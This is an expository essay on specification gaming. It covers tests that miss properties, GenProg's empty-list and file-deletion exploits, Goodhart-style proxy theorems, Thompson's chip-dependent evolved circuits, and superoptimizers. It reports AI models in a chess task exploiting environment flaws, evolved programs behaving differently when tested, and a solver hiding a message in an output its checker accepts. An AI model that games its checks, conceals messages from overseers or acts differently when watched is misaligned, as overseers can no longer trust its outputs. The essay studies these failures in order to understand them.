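# Optimizers that satisfy a specification and exploit what it leaves out

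## What a specification settles and what it leaves open

Engineers solve many problems by search. A program generates candidates, a test scores each one, and the search returns one that scores well. The result might be a circuit that tells two tones apart, a shorter program with the same outputs as a longer one, or a proof that a proof-checking program accepts. The test places no limits on properties it leaves out, and sometimes the chosen candidate works only because of those properties. AI researchers call one variety of this *specification gaming*. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define it in *Specification gaming* as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then.

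According to one proposal in AI safety, a very capable AI system would be safe if people gave it only problems whose answers they can check. How safe this would make the system depends on how much a successful check rules out.

A *specification* is the set of stated conditions that an output must meet, whether written as tests, a score, a contract on a function or a theorem. Its *satisfying set* is all the outputs that meet those conditions. An *optimizer* is any process that searches many candidates for one that scores well, such as evolution, random search, a constraint solver or a trained AI model. A *checker* is the program or procedure that accepts or rejects an output against the specification. The optimizer returns one member of the satisfying set, and the specification does not determine which one.

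### Sorting a list, then a deck of cards

GenProg, a program-repair tool from 2009, mutates the code of a faulty program and favours the variants that pass more of its tests. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory tried it on a faulty sorting program whose tests checked whether the output was in order. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), GenProg's repaired program always returned an empty list. Weimer, one of GenProg's makers, gives the same account in a 2013 keynote, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, and adds that more tests produced a better repair.

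The tests correctly treated an empty list as sorted, since it has no two elements in the wrong order. The formal definition of "sorted" in Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a textbook chapter on machine-checked proof, begins with the clause that the empty list is sorted. But the tests omitted a second condition that the textbook includes. The chapter defines a sorting algorithm as correct if, for every possible input list, the output is sorted and is a permutation of the input, meaning the same elements rearranged.

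A list of plain numbers has only one ordered rearrangement, because two 7s are interchangeable, so the two conditions together determine the output. A specification that asks for a 52-card deck in order of rank, with no condition on suits, allows many outputs. The four sevens must sit together, but they can be in any of 4! = 24 orders, and the same holds for each of the thirteen ranks. A shuffled deck can therefore be sorted in (4!)^13 ways, or about 8.8 × 10^17. The base-2 logarithm of that number is 59.6, so whoever sorts the deck can make 59 free yes-or-no choices and still satisfy the specification. Those choices are enough to encode any twelve-letter message for a recipient who knows the code.

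Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecAgent*, a system in which language models write specifications for C programs, put this freedom in terms of sets. Take a program f as the set B(f) of all pairs (i, o) in which o is the program's output on input i. Take a specification S as the set B(S) of all pairs it permits. The program meets the specification when

B(f) ⊆ B(S).

The same inclusion describes *refinement*, in which a new program does only what the old program or the specification allowed. The new program can narrow the allowed behaviours in any way. A card sorter that always puts spades first within each rank refines the rank-only specification, and so does one that spells out a message. Compilers rely heavily on the same freedom through undefined behaviour, the cases where a programming language's rules set no requirements.

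Ma and colleagues also built a test for whether a contract leaves a function's result open. It calls the function twice with identical arguments and uses a verifier to try to prove, from the contract and not the code, that the two results are equal. If the proof succeeds, the contract fixes the return value, though not necessarily anything else the function does. The proof would fail for a contract that only requires cards to be sorted by rank, because one call could put the seven of hearts first and the other the seven of clubs, and both results would satisfy the contract. A failed proof is only evidence of a loose contract, since the verifier may have been too weak to find a proof.

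### Some inputs, all inputs, and the trusted base

A shuffled deck can arrive in 52! orders, about 8 × 10^67. A test suite tries some of them, perhaps a few million. A program that stored the right answers for those and returned nonsense for the rest would pass. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) draws the usual contrast between testing, which checks a specification on finitely many inputs, and proof, which covers all of them. For insertion sort, the proof is short. It shows that inserting a card in its place in a sorted list leaves the list sorted, with no other card added or lost. Induction then extends the result to lists of every length, without running the program.

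A proof that a program is correct for all inputs covers all inputs in a mathematical model of the program. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, described a bug in a binary search that the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved correct and tested. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. The program computed the middle position as (l + r) / 2, where l and r are the two ends of the remaining stretch. This is correct in ordinary arithmetic, but a 32-bit signed integer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. If l is 1.2 billion and r is 1.8 billion, the sum wraps round to about −1.29 billion, and the computed middle is a negative position. Computing l + (r − l) / 2 instead fixes the bug. According to *a survey of binary search*, people have since argued about whether the algorithm or the integer type is at fault.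 Either way, the proof still holds for integers with no upper limit.

That failure was in the *trusted base*, which is everything that must work correctly for the checker's verdict to be reliable. For a proof about sorting, that includes the proof-checking program, the compiler that turns the verified source into machine code, the processor, and the assumption that the machine's numbers behave like the model's. For a test, it includes the test script, the stored list of right answers, and the operating system's report of whether the program crashed. A proof removes the worry about untried inputs, but it still depends on a trusted base, which can be larger than the one behind a simple test.

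### Four places where a gap can lie

The empty list met the written conditions but was not what people wanted. No checker can close this gap on its own because, as Lahiri insists, only the user knows what the user wanted. Expert reviewers can miss the gap too. In Lahiri's example, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a function that returns the elements common to two lists. The specification required every element of the result to occur in both lists, and it forbade repeats. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but the empty list always satisfies it. It should have required an element to be in the result *if and only if* it is in both lists. An automated method exposed the error by replacing correct outputs with wrong ones and counting how many the specification rejected.

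Newer models make similar mistakes. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a test environment for AI-written specifications, records that gpt5.3-codex was meant to require that paired numbers have no common factor, but instead required only that they not both be even, so the pair (3, 6) passes. A verifier could then give the user a formal proof for an incorrect program. In the same test environment, gemini-3.1pro made the opposite mistake and wrote a condition so convoluted that it rejected correct solutions. An overly strict specification tends to be easier to notice than a loose one, because good answers fail. Lehman and colleagues describe a loose specification in optics, where an evolutionary search beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick because nobody had thought to limit the thickness.

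Some properties stay out of a specification because its language cannot express them. "Sorted, and a permutation of the input" constrains only the relation between input and output, so it cannot distinguish between programs that compute the same outputs. Insertion sort needs at most 1,326 comparisons to order 52 cards. A program that tried arrangements in a fixed scrambled order until one came up sorted would also satisfy the specification, but it would try something like 10^50 of them. The textbook chapter discusses the time and memory that insertion sort uses but proves nothing about either. A richer language can express part of this, for instance with a theorem that bounds the number of steps, but the specification would still not cover the power the processor draws while it sorts.

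A third kind of gap lies between the specification and the checker. Weimer describes tests that compared a program's output file with a second file, trusted-output.txt, which held the right answer. GenProg's solution deleted the trusted file and output nothing, and the comparison counted that as a match. The condition "produce the right answer" was sound, but the checker relied on a file that the candidate programs could delete. In another of his cases, two layers of test software interpreted the number a program returns to the operating system when it finishes differently, so a program that always crashed was recorded as passing.

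All of these concern the final output, but the search itself also acts on the world. Weimer reports that while GenProg was trying out candidate patches, some of them killed the shell that had launched them. Others allocated memory without end, until the operating system killed GenProg to free some. Others emailed developers so often that Amazon, whose cloud service ran the experiments, sent a warning about spam. A condition on outputs does not restrict what candidates do during the search, even if it is so tight that only one patch satisfies it.

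### Drift

A search may come to use a gap in the specification without any pressure to do so, because nothing penalises the result for depending on something outside the specification. This can be called drift. The textbook's insertion sort uses the test "less than or equal to" when it places a new element. Applied to cards, that test keeps the four sevens in their order of arrival. If the test is changed to "less than", the sevens come out in reverse order of arrival. Both versions meet the rank-only specification, and a programmer might pick either without thinking about it. If another program later needs one of the two orders, it depends on a choice nobody made on purpose. The classic case in hardware is Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on the physics of one particular chip.

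The most systematic evidence for drift comes from machine learning. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different predictors that score equally well on held-out data. They trained models that were identical except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting point, and then ran stress tests on properties that the ordinary score does not measure. Models with matching scores performed differently on these tests in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. The differences suggest that training picked arbitrarily from many predictors that satisfied the specification, because unsuitable training data alone would probably have made every model fail in the same way.

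### Cost pressure

When an omitted property competes with the score for some resource, a search tends to sacrifice that property. For example, a score that rewards a sorter for speed alone will favour programs that use more memory to save time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, give conditions under which such trades must lead to a bad outcome.

In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L, and has a utility U that is continuous and strictly increasing in each. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are feasible. C is also continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some of a shared budget. Each attribute i has a minimum value b_i. The person gives a machine a proxy, which is a continuous and strictly increasing function of only some of the attributes. The machine then moves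 the world through feasible states, raising the proxy to its highest feasible value, or without limit if there is no highest value.

If the state settles down, every unmentioned attribute ends at its floor. If one were higher, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy. The floor may be tolerable, but the main theorem identifies when it is not. Suppose that for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact set. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then for any u, however low, any such proxy, and any unmentioned attribute k, there is a threshold B such that if the floor b_k is below B, fully optimizing the proxy leaves the person with utility of u or less. The converse also holds, so the guarantee fails without compactness.

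The proof starts from a state with the highest proxy value among the feasible states with utility at least u, which exists by compactness. Lowering attribute k slightly from that state frees budget to raise an attribute the proxy mentions. The proxy is then higher than in any feasible state with utility at least u, so a machine that fully maximizes it must end in a state with utility below u. The proof needs the low floor because without it there might be no room to lower k.

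A two-variable case shows the size of the effect. Let U = −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), with the budget x + y ≤ 6, and let the proxy be x alone. Each further unit of x or y is worth half as much as the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns of this sort are sufficient for compactness when benefits and costs add up across attributes and every unit has some minimum cost. The world starts at (0, 0), and y cannot fall below −4.

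| x (in the proxy) | y (left out) | Utility U |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 6 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 7 | −1 | −2.01 |
| 8 | −2 | −4.00 |
| 10 | −4 | −16.00 |

Up to x = 6 the machine uses only unspent budget, and the person gains. After that, each added unit of x is taken from y, and the loss roughly doubles at every step while the proxy keeps rising. The person's best possible outcome is x = y = 3, with a utility of −0.25. If u is the starting utility of −2, the threshold B is about −0.99. If the floor on y were 0 instead of −4, the machine would stop at x = 6 and the person would be better off than at the start.

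The theorem does not apply where the omitted property cannot fall far enough to matter, or where that property draws on no common budget, since C must increase in every attribute. It also fails for a utility of x + y under the same budget, because each unit of y given up allows another unit of x that is worth just as much. The theorem assumes a fixed proxy and optimization carried to the limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a machine would do no such harm if it held every unmentioned attribute at its starting value, though they concede that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes. A person who could revise the proxy often enough would also gain, provided the machine moved slowly and wasted nothing.

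The theorem also does not cover pass-or-fail tests. A proxy that is flat once the test passes is not strictly increasing, and a search that stops at the first acceptable output gains nothing more by sacrificing the omitted property. But many of the searches engineers run choose the shortest or fastest output among those that pass, which restores the pressure to sacrifice that property.

Later researchers study how often optimizing a proxy does harm, without assuming a budget. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the difference between the measure and the true goal as a random quantity. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of its distribution, which describes how likely very large discrepancies are. With long tails, pushing the measure further is more likely to damage the goal; in a milder case, the extra effort is merely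 useless. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), in which the measure becomes less and less informative about the goal, yet the goal still reaches its maximum. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose AI, since the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the measure leaves free. Their argument relies on a judgement about which tails to expect, and they acknowledge that nobody can measure those tails in advance.

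*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) has a result closer to the table above. It considers an agent that knows its environment and exactly maximizes a fixed objective defined on outcomes. Under the paper's conditions, the designer would have to supply impractically many bits of information about the true preferences to avoid catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour is safe. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount gives good outcomes, much as stopping at x = 6 does. The conditions describe complex environments with a vast range of possible strategies, so they probably don't apply to a program that sorts cards.

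### Choice by the solver

A solver with aims of its own could use a gap on purpose. The checker accepts all 8.8 × 10^17 correctly sorted decks, and they all have the same score, so the solver would return the one that served its aims, perhaps the one with the twelve-letter message. This choice is deliberate, unlike drift, and it doesn't improve the score, as a choice made under cost pressure would.

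It is hard to tell choice apart from the other two by looking at results. Lehman and colleagues recount an experiment by Charles Ofria with self-copying computer programs, in which he tried to stop mutations from making the programs copy themselves faster. His system measured every mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted any that copied itself faster than its parent. Copying rates still rose, because the inputs in the test environment never varied and the programs had evolved to stop copying whenever those inputs appeared. When Ofria randomised the inputs, the programs evolved to sometimes skip the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed the test. In a person this would be fairly sophisticated deception, but here mutation and selection produced it without any intention.

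Explicit reasoning about a loophole does not prove that a model has aims of its own either. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment in which reasoning models such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were told to win against a chess engine. The models often exploited flaws in the chess environment once they inferred that they could not win by legal play. They were still pursuing the objective they had been given, as simpler optimizers do, but with a more capable search.

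Since the solver's motive is hard to infer from its output, one response is to give the solver fewer choices. This is easy with cards. If the specification requires spades, hearts, diamonds and clubs in that order within each rank, only one ordering of the deck satisfies it, so the order can't carry a message. The solver could still encode a message in the time it takes to return the deck, which the specification leaves open.

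## Evolved circuits that used the physics of one chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary search to design a circuit that tells two audio tones apart. He scored every candidate by running it on a real chip instead of in a simulation. Retellings have exaggerated parts of the story, so the details below come from Thompson (1996), *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, unless another source is named.

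### The tone discriminator

The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a grid of small logic cells that software can rewire. Bits in an on-chip memory set the logic function each cell computes and its connections to its four neighbours. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the 64 by 64 grid, with one fixed input and one fixed output. Each cell took 18 bits to describe, so a string of 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. There are 2^1800 such strings, or about 10^542.

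The input was a square wave at either 1 kHz or 10 kHz, and the output was supposed to stay at 5 volts for one tone and 0 volts for the other. This would be easy with a clock to time the gaps between pulses, or with a resistor and capacitor as a filter, but Thompson supplied neither. A signal crosses a cell in a few nanoseconds, while the slower tone repeats once a millisecond, so the circuit had to measure a signal much slower than its parts, which many people thought was impossible.

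The search began with 50 random strings. In each generation, the best string survived unchanged. The other 49 were offspring of parents chosen by rank, with the top string expected to have twice as many offspring as the middle one. With probability 0.7, the search cut two parents' strings at one point and joined a piece of one to a piece of the other. Mutation then flipped an average of 2.7 bits per string. The run tested roughly 250,000 circuits at about five seconds each, which took two to three weeks.

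In each test, the circuit received ten half-second bursts of tone in random order, five at each frequency. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage over each burst t to give a reading i_t. With S₁ as the set of 1 kHz bursts and S₁₀ as the set of 10 kHz bursts, the score was

fitness = (1/10) · | k₁ Σ_{t∈S₁} i_t − k₂ Σ_{t∈S₁₀} i_t |.

The first sum is large if the output is high during the 1 kHz bursts, and the second is large if it is high during the 10 kHz bursts. A good circuit makes one sum large and the other close to zero. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so either tone can give the high output. Around generation 1,400, the best circuit's output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone, but by generation 2,800 it was low for that tone.

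The constants k₁ and k₂ correct a measurement error. A circuit that merely copies its input to its output is high half the time for both tones, so it should score zero. But the integrator's readings differed slightly between the two frequencies, and with both constants set to 1, copying circuits scored so well that the search got stuck on them. Thompson measured the discrepancy and set the constants to 1/30,730.746 and 1/30,527.973, which differ by about 0.7%. He had also tried scoring only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1, but this failed because the search depended on rewarding very small improvements.

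The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220 the best one was copying its input, and by generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes. The spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. Thompson let the search run for about 1,000 more generations, saw no further change, and took the best circuit of generation 5,000 as the final one. The paper therefore supports both retellings that give 4,000 generations and those that give 5,000.

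Thompson wrote that the output waveforms partway through the run "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A logic gate is physically a small group of transistors that amplifies strongly, and its output normally saturates at fully high or fully low. Digital designers follow rules that keep gates in those two states so that they can treat the chip as pure logic. Thompson imposed no such rules, so the search could use the voltages in between.

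### Cells with no path to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first discarded the cells and wires that had no path to the output, which left about half. Then a program repeatedly picked a cell, fixed its output at a constant 0 or 1, and tested the circuit again. If the score held, the cell stayed fixed. The program gradually built up the largest set of cells that could be fixed without lowering the score, and 32 cells remained outside it.

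A few of those 32 cells had no path to the output, yet freezing them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson concluded that they affected their neighbours by some route other than the normal wiring. He suggested the shared power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish either.

Popular accounts exaggerate how much the circuit depended on its unconnected cells. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) reports that five of the 37 working gates were disconnected, and that the chip could no longer tell the tones apart if any one of the five was disabled. It gives magnetic flux as the likely cause. In Thompson's paper, freezing one of the unconnected cells in the top-left corner only added stray pulses or a small delay. These effects were so slight that the automatic procedure missed some of them, and Thompson had to watch the oscilloscope for minutes at a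 time. Freezing the cell at the bottom right did degrade the circuit severely. That cell's own computed output was unused, but two active connections ran through it.

The circuit was also less sensitive to temperature than its reputation suggests. During evolution the chip's case was at about 31°C, plus or minus 5 degrees, and the final circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 31°C it had a wide margin, with a steady high output for any frequency above 4.5 kHz and a steady low one below 1.6 kHz. Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. These changes shifted the frequencies at which the output changed, but the circuit still mostly told the tones apart. For a small fraction of the time, the output for the fast tone dropped to 0 volts at 43°C, and the output for the slow tone jumped to 5 volts at 23.5°C.

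Thompson also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The previously best circuit lost about 7% of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search had recovered perfect performance. Thompson's Sussex colleague Paul Layzell described the loss more starkly, writing in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (1998) that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip, though relatively few further generations restored it. The 1996 paper reports no test on a second chip. When the Sussex researchers later ran one, performance was worse there too.

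Further analysis explained part of the mechanism. The circuit measures the length of each high pulse, which is 500 microseconds for the slow tone and 50 for the fast one, and settles on its output within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse's end. But its feedback loops showed no detectable activity during the pulse. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced the behaviour. The unconnected cells lay next to signal paths whose delays were critical, which probably explains their influence. The analysis did not identify what stores the length of the pulse. Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, call it a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance", meaning unintended storage of charge in the chip's own structure.

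The circuit came to depend on one patch of silicon by drift, since every test took place there.

### Radio signals, an oscilloscope and a soldering iron

Layzell built a test board on which analogue switches could connect individual components in almost any arrangement. In one experiment he used it to evolve oscillators, circuits that produce a regular wave by themselves, from ten transistors and no capacitors. The target frequency was 25 kHz. For an average output frequency f above 60 Hz, the score was

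a + k · (f_min / f_max) · (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the output's amplitude, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest of 20 frequency readings taken over 2 milliseconds. The ratio rewards a steady frequency and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. At or below 60 Hz, where the detector might be picking up hum from the mains supply, only the amplitude counted.

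The amplitude term was included to get the search started. Ten randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, and in preliminary runs that rewarded only oscillation, the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore rewarded any output, even noise. This also rewarded amplifiers, and some circuits scored highly without oscillating stably. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, which were steady enough over 2 milliseconds to score well. The circuit board's copper tracks served as an aerial, connected to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms. Holding a hand near one of these circuits raised its output voltage.

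Ten of the experiment's 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency, though the experiment is sometimes described as a search for an oscillator that produced a radio instead. But swapping the oscillators' transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and simulated versions did not oscillate at all, even when the simulation included the expected stray capacitance.

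Some evolved oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The laboratory had good power supplies and heavy filtering, but the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in the supply voltage. Once reloaded, such a circuit ran whether the iron was on or off, but only if the board's switches were set in the original order. Bird and Layzell suspected that setting them in that order left some initial charge that the circuit needed.

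In an earlier experiment, the measuring equipment became part of the circuit. Layzell evolved a NOT gate, which should give a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one. The test applied 50 high and 50 low inputs in random order, and the score was the difference between the output voltages for high and low inputs. After 2,500 generations, one circuit behaved almost perfectly on the oscilloscope, although it lacked the connection to the 0-volt line that it should have needed. Current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope, which has an internal resistance of 10 million ohms. The gate stopped working when the oscilloscope was unplugged. It did work in a simulation that represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

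That NOT gate did not depend on its particular transistors, however, since it scored almost the same when Layzell replaced the board that held them. Evolved circuits don't always exploit the quirks of individual components, and it is hard to predict which parts of their surroundings they will need.

### Putting robustness into the test

Conventional engineers also have to deal with parts that vary. Layzell's example is the BC109, a common transistor whose gain ranges from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of a particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with only two resistors, but the circuit fails if another BC109 replaces it. Standard designs require only that the gain exceed some minimum, but they use about four times as many external components. An evolutionary search that tests circuits with only one transistor does not select for the tolerance those extra components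 provide.

One remedy is to make the variation part of the test. Thompson had already proposed this for broken parts in *Evolving Fault Tolerant Systems*, with tolerance of faults "becoming part of the task specification". For the tone discriminator, he planned to score every candidate on how well it did across about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures by heat pumps and run at a range of supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so the search would be no slower.

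Layzell considered and rejected two alternatives. He thought restricting the search to parts that are insensitive to temperature would probably not work, because the FPGA's gates were rated for a normal commercial temperature range, yet the discriminator built from them worked only in a narrow one. Heating and cooling a single chip during each test would take far too long, since a test lasts seconds. He thought several chips at different temperatures were the only practical option, but he worried that this would stop the search from using some of the physical effects that made evolved circuits interesting and compact.

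The 1996 run gives some evidence that the approach can work. The temperature varied over about 10 degrees during the run, and the final circuit worked perfectly across that range. The location on the chip never changed, and the best circuit performed 7% worse when it was moved. With only one circuit this is suggestive at most, but it is consistent with evolved circuits tolerating the variation present during testing and not necessarily more. Thompson wrote that success was not certain, since no set of test chips can include every combination of conditions.

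He called the apparatus the Evolvatron. In *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (2000), Thompson and Layzell returned to the problem of evolving robust circuits.

Keeping a whole population of evolved circuits can also help when a component fails or the circuit is moved. In a later NOT gate experiment with ten transistors, Layzell's best circuit used eight of them and failed if any one of the eight was removed. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one of the 50 circuits in the population still scored more than 75% of the maximum. Similarly, when Thompson moved to another part of the chip, a different member of the population was nearly perfect there. Layzell suggested that a manufacturer could ship a population of designs and let each device use whichever one suits it.

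Another option is to repeat the search whenever conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes circuits that redesign themselves while operating, for missions where temperatures may fall below −220°C or rise above 470°C. The specification then only has to cover the circuit's current conditions, but the device must carry a test good enough to identify a working circuit without an engineer.

### Attempts on modern chips

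Thompson's experiment was hard to repeat for many years because Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which had a publicly documented configuration format, and manufacturers moved to encrypted formats that a search could not manipulate bit by bit. *Evolution in Materio*, a paper on computing with the physics of materials, mentions one other tone discriminator evolved on an FPGA, as well as oscillators evolved by Huelsbergen and colleagues. Hobbyists and researchers later reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, which let Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revive the method in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (2021).

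They first measured how much chips of the same model differ. They hand-designed a simple oscillator in which a signal runs around a chain of cells, and loaded it onto four of these chips at room temperature. The frequencies ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a spread of nearly 6%. Any evolved circuit that relies on exact delays would face differences of that size when moved to another chip.

Next they evolved a slower oscillator, a task Thompson had also worked on. The circuits had 96 cells and no clock, and the population was again 50. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was 1/|f − n|, where f is the target count and n the measured one. Within 100 generations a circuit reached the maximum score. But an oscilloscope showed that its output stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals, and each return from a dip counted as a pulse.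 Over time the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. The score depended on the number of pulses in one second and not on their spacing, so the specification had a gap even on the chip where the circuit evolved.

It transferred much worse than Thompson's discriminator had. On two of three other chips it produced no measurable output, and on the third it ran at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. When Whitley and colleagues heated the original chip to 62°C, the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude before the output fell to 0 volts. After refrigeration at 7°C, the circuit gave no output for several minutes. In both cases normal behaviour returned at the usual operating temperature. These tests covered one evolved circuit on four chips, so they confirm that such dependence occurs on modern hardware but not how common it is. Whitley and colleagues were still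 evolving the tone discriminator, which takes much longer, when they wrote.

Dependence on a single device can be useful when the design doesn't have to work on any other. Whitley and colleagues cite work by Takahashi and others in which an evolutionary search adjusted the clock timing of individual chips after manufacture to compensate for each chip's imperfections.

### From measured circuits to proved ones

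The Sussex experiments were designed to give evolution as much freedom as possible. Thompson left out the clock and the digital design rules to see what a search would do with the raw silicon. Most commercial designers keep both, which removes many of the routes described above, though commercial chips have unwanted physical effects too. The published cases are the ones that researchers noticed and found worth explaining, so they are a poor guide to how often a search depends on its surroundings.

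Fitness in these experiments was a physical measurement, so any physical property that changed the measured voltage could change which circuits survived, whether or not anyone had thought of it. In a simulation, the search can use only the effects that someone has programmed. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulated search could not have produced their radio, because nobody would have included the emissions of nearby computers in the model.

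But a search can also exploit a simulator's mistakes. Lehman and colleagues describe a 1997 project by Robert Feldt to evolve a controller for the cable that stops aircraft landing on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once. They applied so much force that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero, which counted as a very gentle landing. These controllers would have wrecked any real aircraft, whereas Thompson's circuit worked on the chip where it evolved. In an earlier project by Karl Sims, simulated swimming creatures twitched small body parts very fast because the errors in the simulator's arithmetic then added up to free energy.

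A formal proof about a circuit also starts from a model. In the usual digital model of an FPGA, a cell with no path to the output cannot affect it, so a checker based on that model would probably have rejected Thompson's circuit. If a search's only feedback is whether a proof succeeds, it cannot discover by trial and error that temperature or stray radio signals help. A solver with prior knowledge of the chip's physics could exploit these effects without that feedback. The search could also still return a circuit that works in the model but fails on a real chip, if the model leaves out something the circuit needs.

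## Superoptimizers and the equivalence check

A processor's manual defines what each instruction should do, so a checker can reason about a program far more completely than about the voltages in Thompson's chip. A *superoptimizer* takes a short program and searches for the best program that behaves the same, where best usually means shortest or fastest. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) describes ordinary optimizing compilers as applying a fixed sequence of analyses and rewrites. A superoptimizer searches among whole programs, so its answer may use a different method from the original. The original program serves as the specification, so nobody has to write one, but someone has to decide which parts of the original's behaviour count and how to compare them.

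### Trying every short program

*Superoptimizer* (Massalin, 1987) describes a search that generated every sequence of instructions from a chosen set, from shortest to longest, and stopped at the first that matched the original program. One example was a function that returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A C compiler turned it into nine instructions for the Motorola 68020 processor, and clever programmers could write it in six. The search found a version with four instructions and no comparisons or jumps. The number x starts in register d0 and the answer ends in register d1. The carry flag is a single bit that records a carry or borrow from the previous step.

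| Instruction | x negative | x zero | x positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double d0, which pushes its sign bit into the carry | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 0 |
| Subtract d1 and the carry from d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 0 |
| Subtract d0 and the carry from 0, and store the result in d0 | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
| Add d1 and the carry to d1 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

Massalin's first version compared programs exactly, by expressing each one's output as a formula in Boolean logic. It handled about 40 programs per second, enough to search sequences of up to three instructions. Massalin then added a quicker filter, which ran each candidate on chosen inputs and compared the results with the original's, raising the speed to 50,000 programs per second. For the sign function, the inputs were −1000, 0 and 456, followed by every number from −1024 to 1024. Programs that passed the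 filter very rarely failed the exact comparison, so Massalin dropped it and inspected the winning programs by hand. Massalin had not yet found an incorrect one.

Those inputs cover 2,049 of about 4.3 billion. If the first and third instructions worked on only the lower 16 bits of d0, the program would be just as short and pass every test, but it would return 0 for 65,536. The program the search returned is correct on all inputs, including −2^31, where doubling leaves zero in d0 and the answer depends on a carry left over from the second instruction. John Regehr, a compiler researcher at the University of Utah, wrote in a 2013 blog post that a search that checked its candidates only with tests was "perfectly capable of emitting incorrect code". Massalin's record suggests that this seldom happens with a dozen instructions and carefully chosen tests.

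### A random walk with a proof at the end

Trying every program of twelve instructions took Massalin's computer several hours, and each further instruction multiplies the work. Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken (2012), in *Stochastic Superoptimization*, replaced the exhaustive search with a random walk. Their system, STOKE, repeatedly makes a random change to a program for ordinary 64-bit PC processors. It may change an operation or one of its operands, swap two instructions, or insert or delete one. A candidate R for replacing the original program T has the cost

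c(R; T) = eq(R; T) + perf(R; T).

The first term is zero if the two programs are equal and otherwise measures how wrong R is. The second is lower for faster programs, and STOKE estimates it from the average time each instruction takes. A changed program R* replaces R with probability

min(1, exp(−β · [c(R*; T) − c(R; T)])), with β = 0.1.

The walk always accepts a change that lowers the cost. It also accepts about 37% of changes that raise the cost by 10 and about 0.7% of those that raise it by 50, so it can pass through worse programs on the way to better ones. *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) writes the same cost with an explicit weight on each term, which shows that a fast program with a few wrong bits can have a lower cost during the search than a slow correct one. At the end, STOKE discards every program whose first term is not zero.

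For most of the walk, STOKE computes the first term from tests. By default, it runs each candidate on 32 random inputs and counts the bits by which the results differ from the original's, adding penalties for crashes and for reading undefined values. An emulator could run almost 500,000 tests per second, while a symbolic validator, which proves equivalence, could check fewer than 100 candidates per second. STOKE therefore calls the validator only when a candidate passes every test. The validator uses a solver to search for a starting state from which the candidate and the original give different results. If the solver finds one, STOKE adds that state as a new test.

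With this arrangement, STOKE improved a piece of the OpenSSL cryptography library. Its version was 16 lines shorter and 1.6 times faster than the code the gcc compiler produced at full optimization, and slightly faster than an expert's handwritten code.

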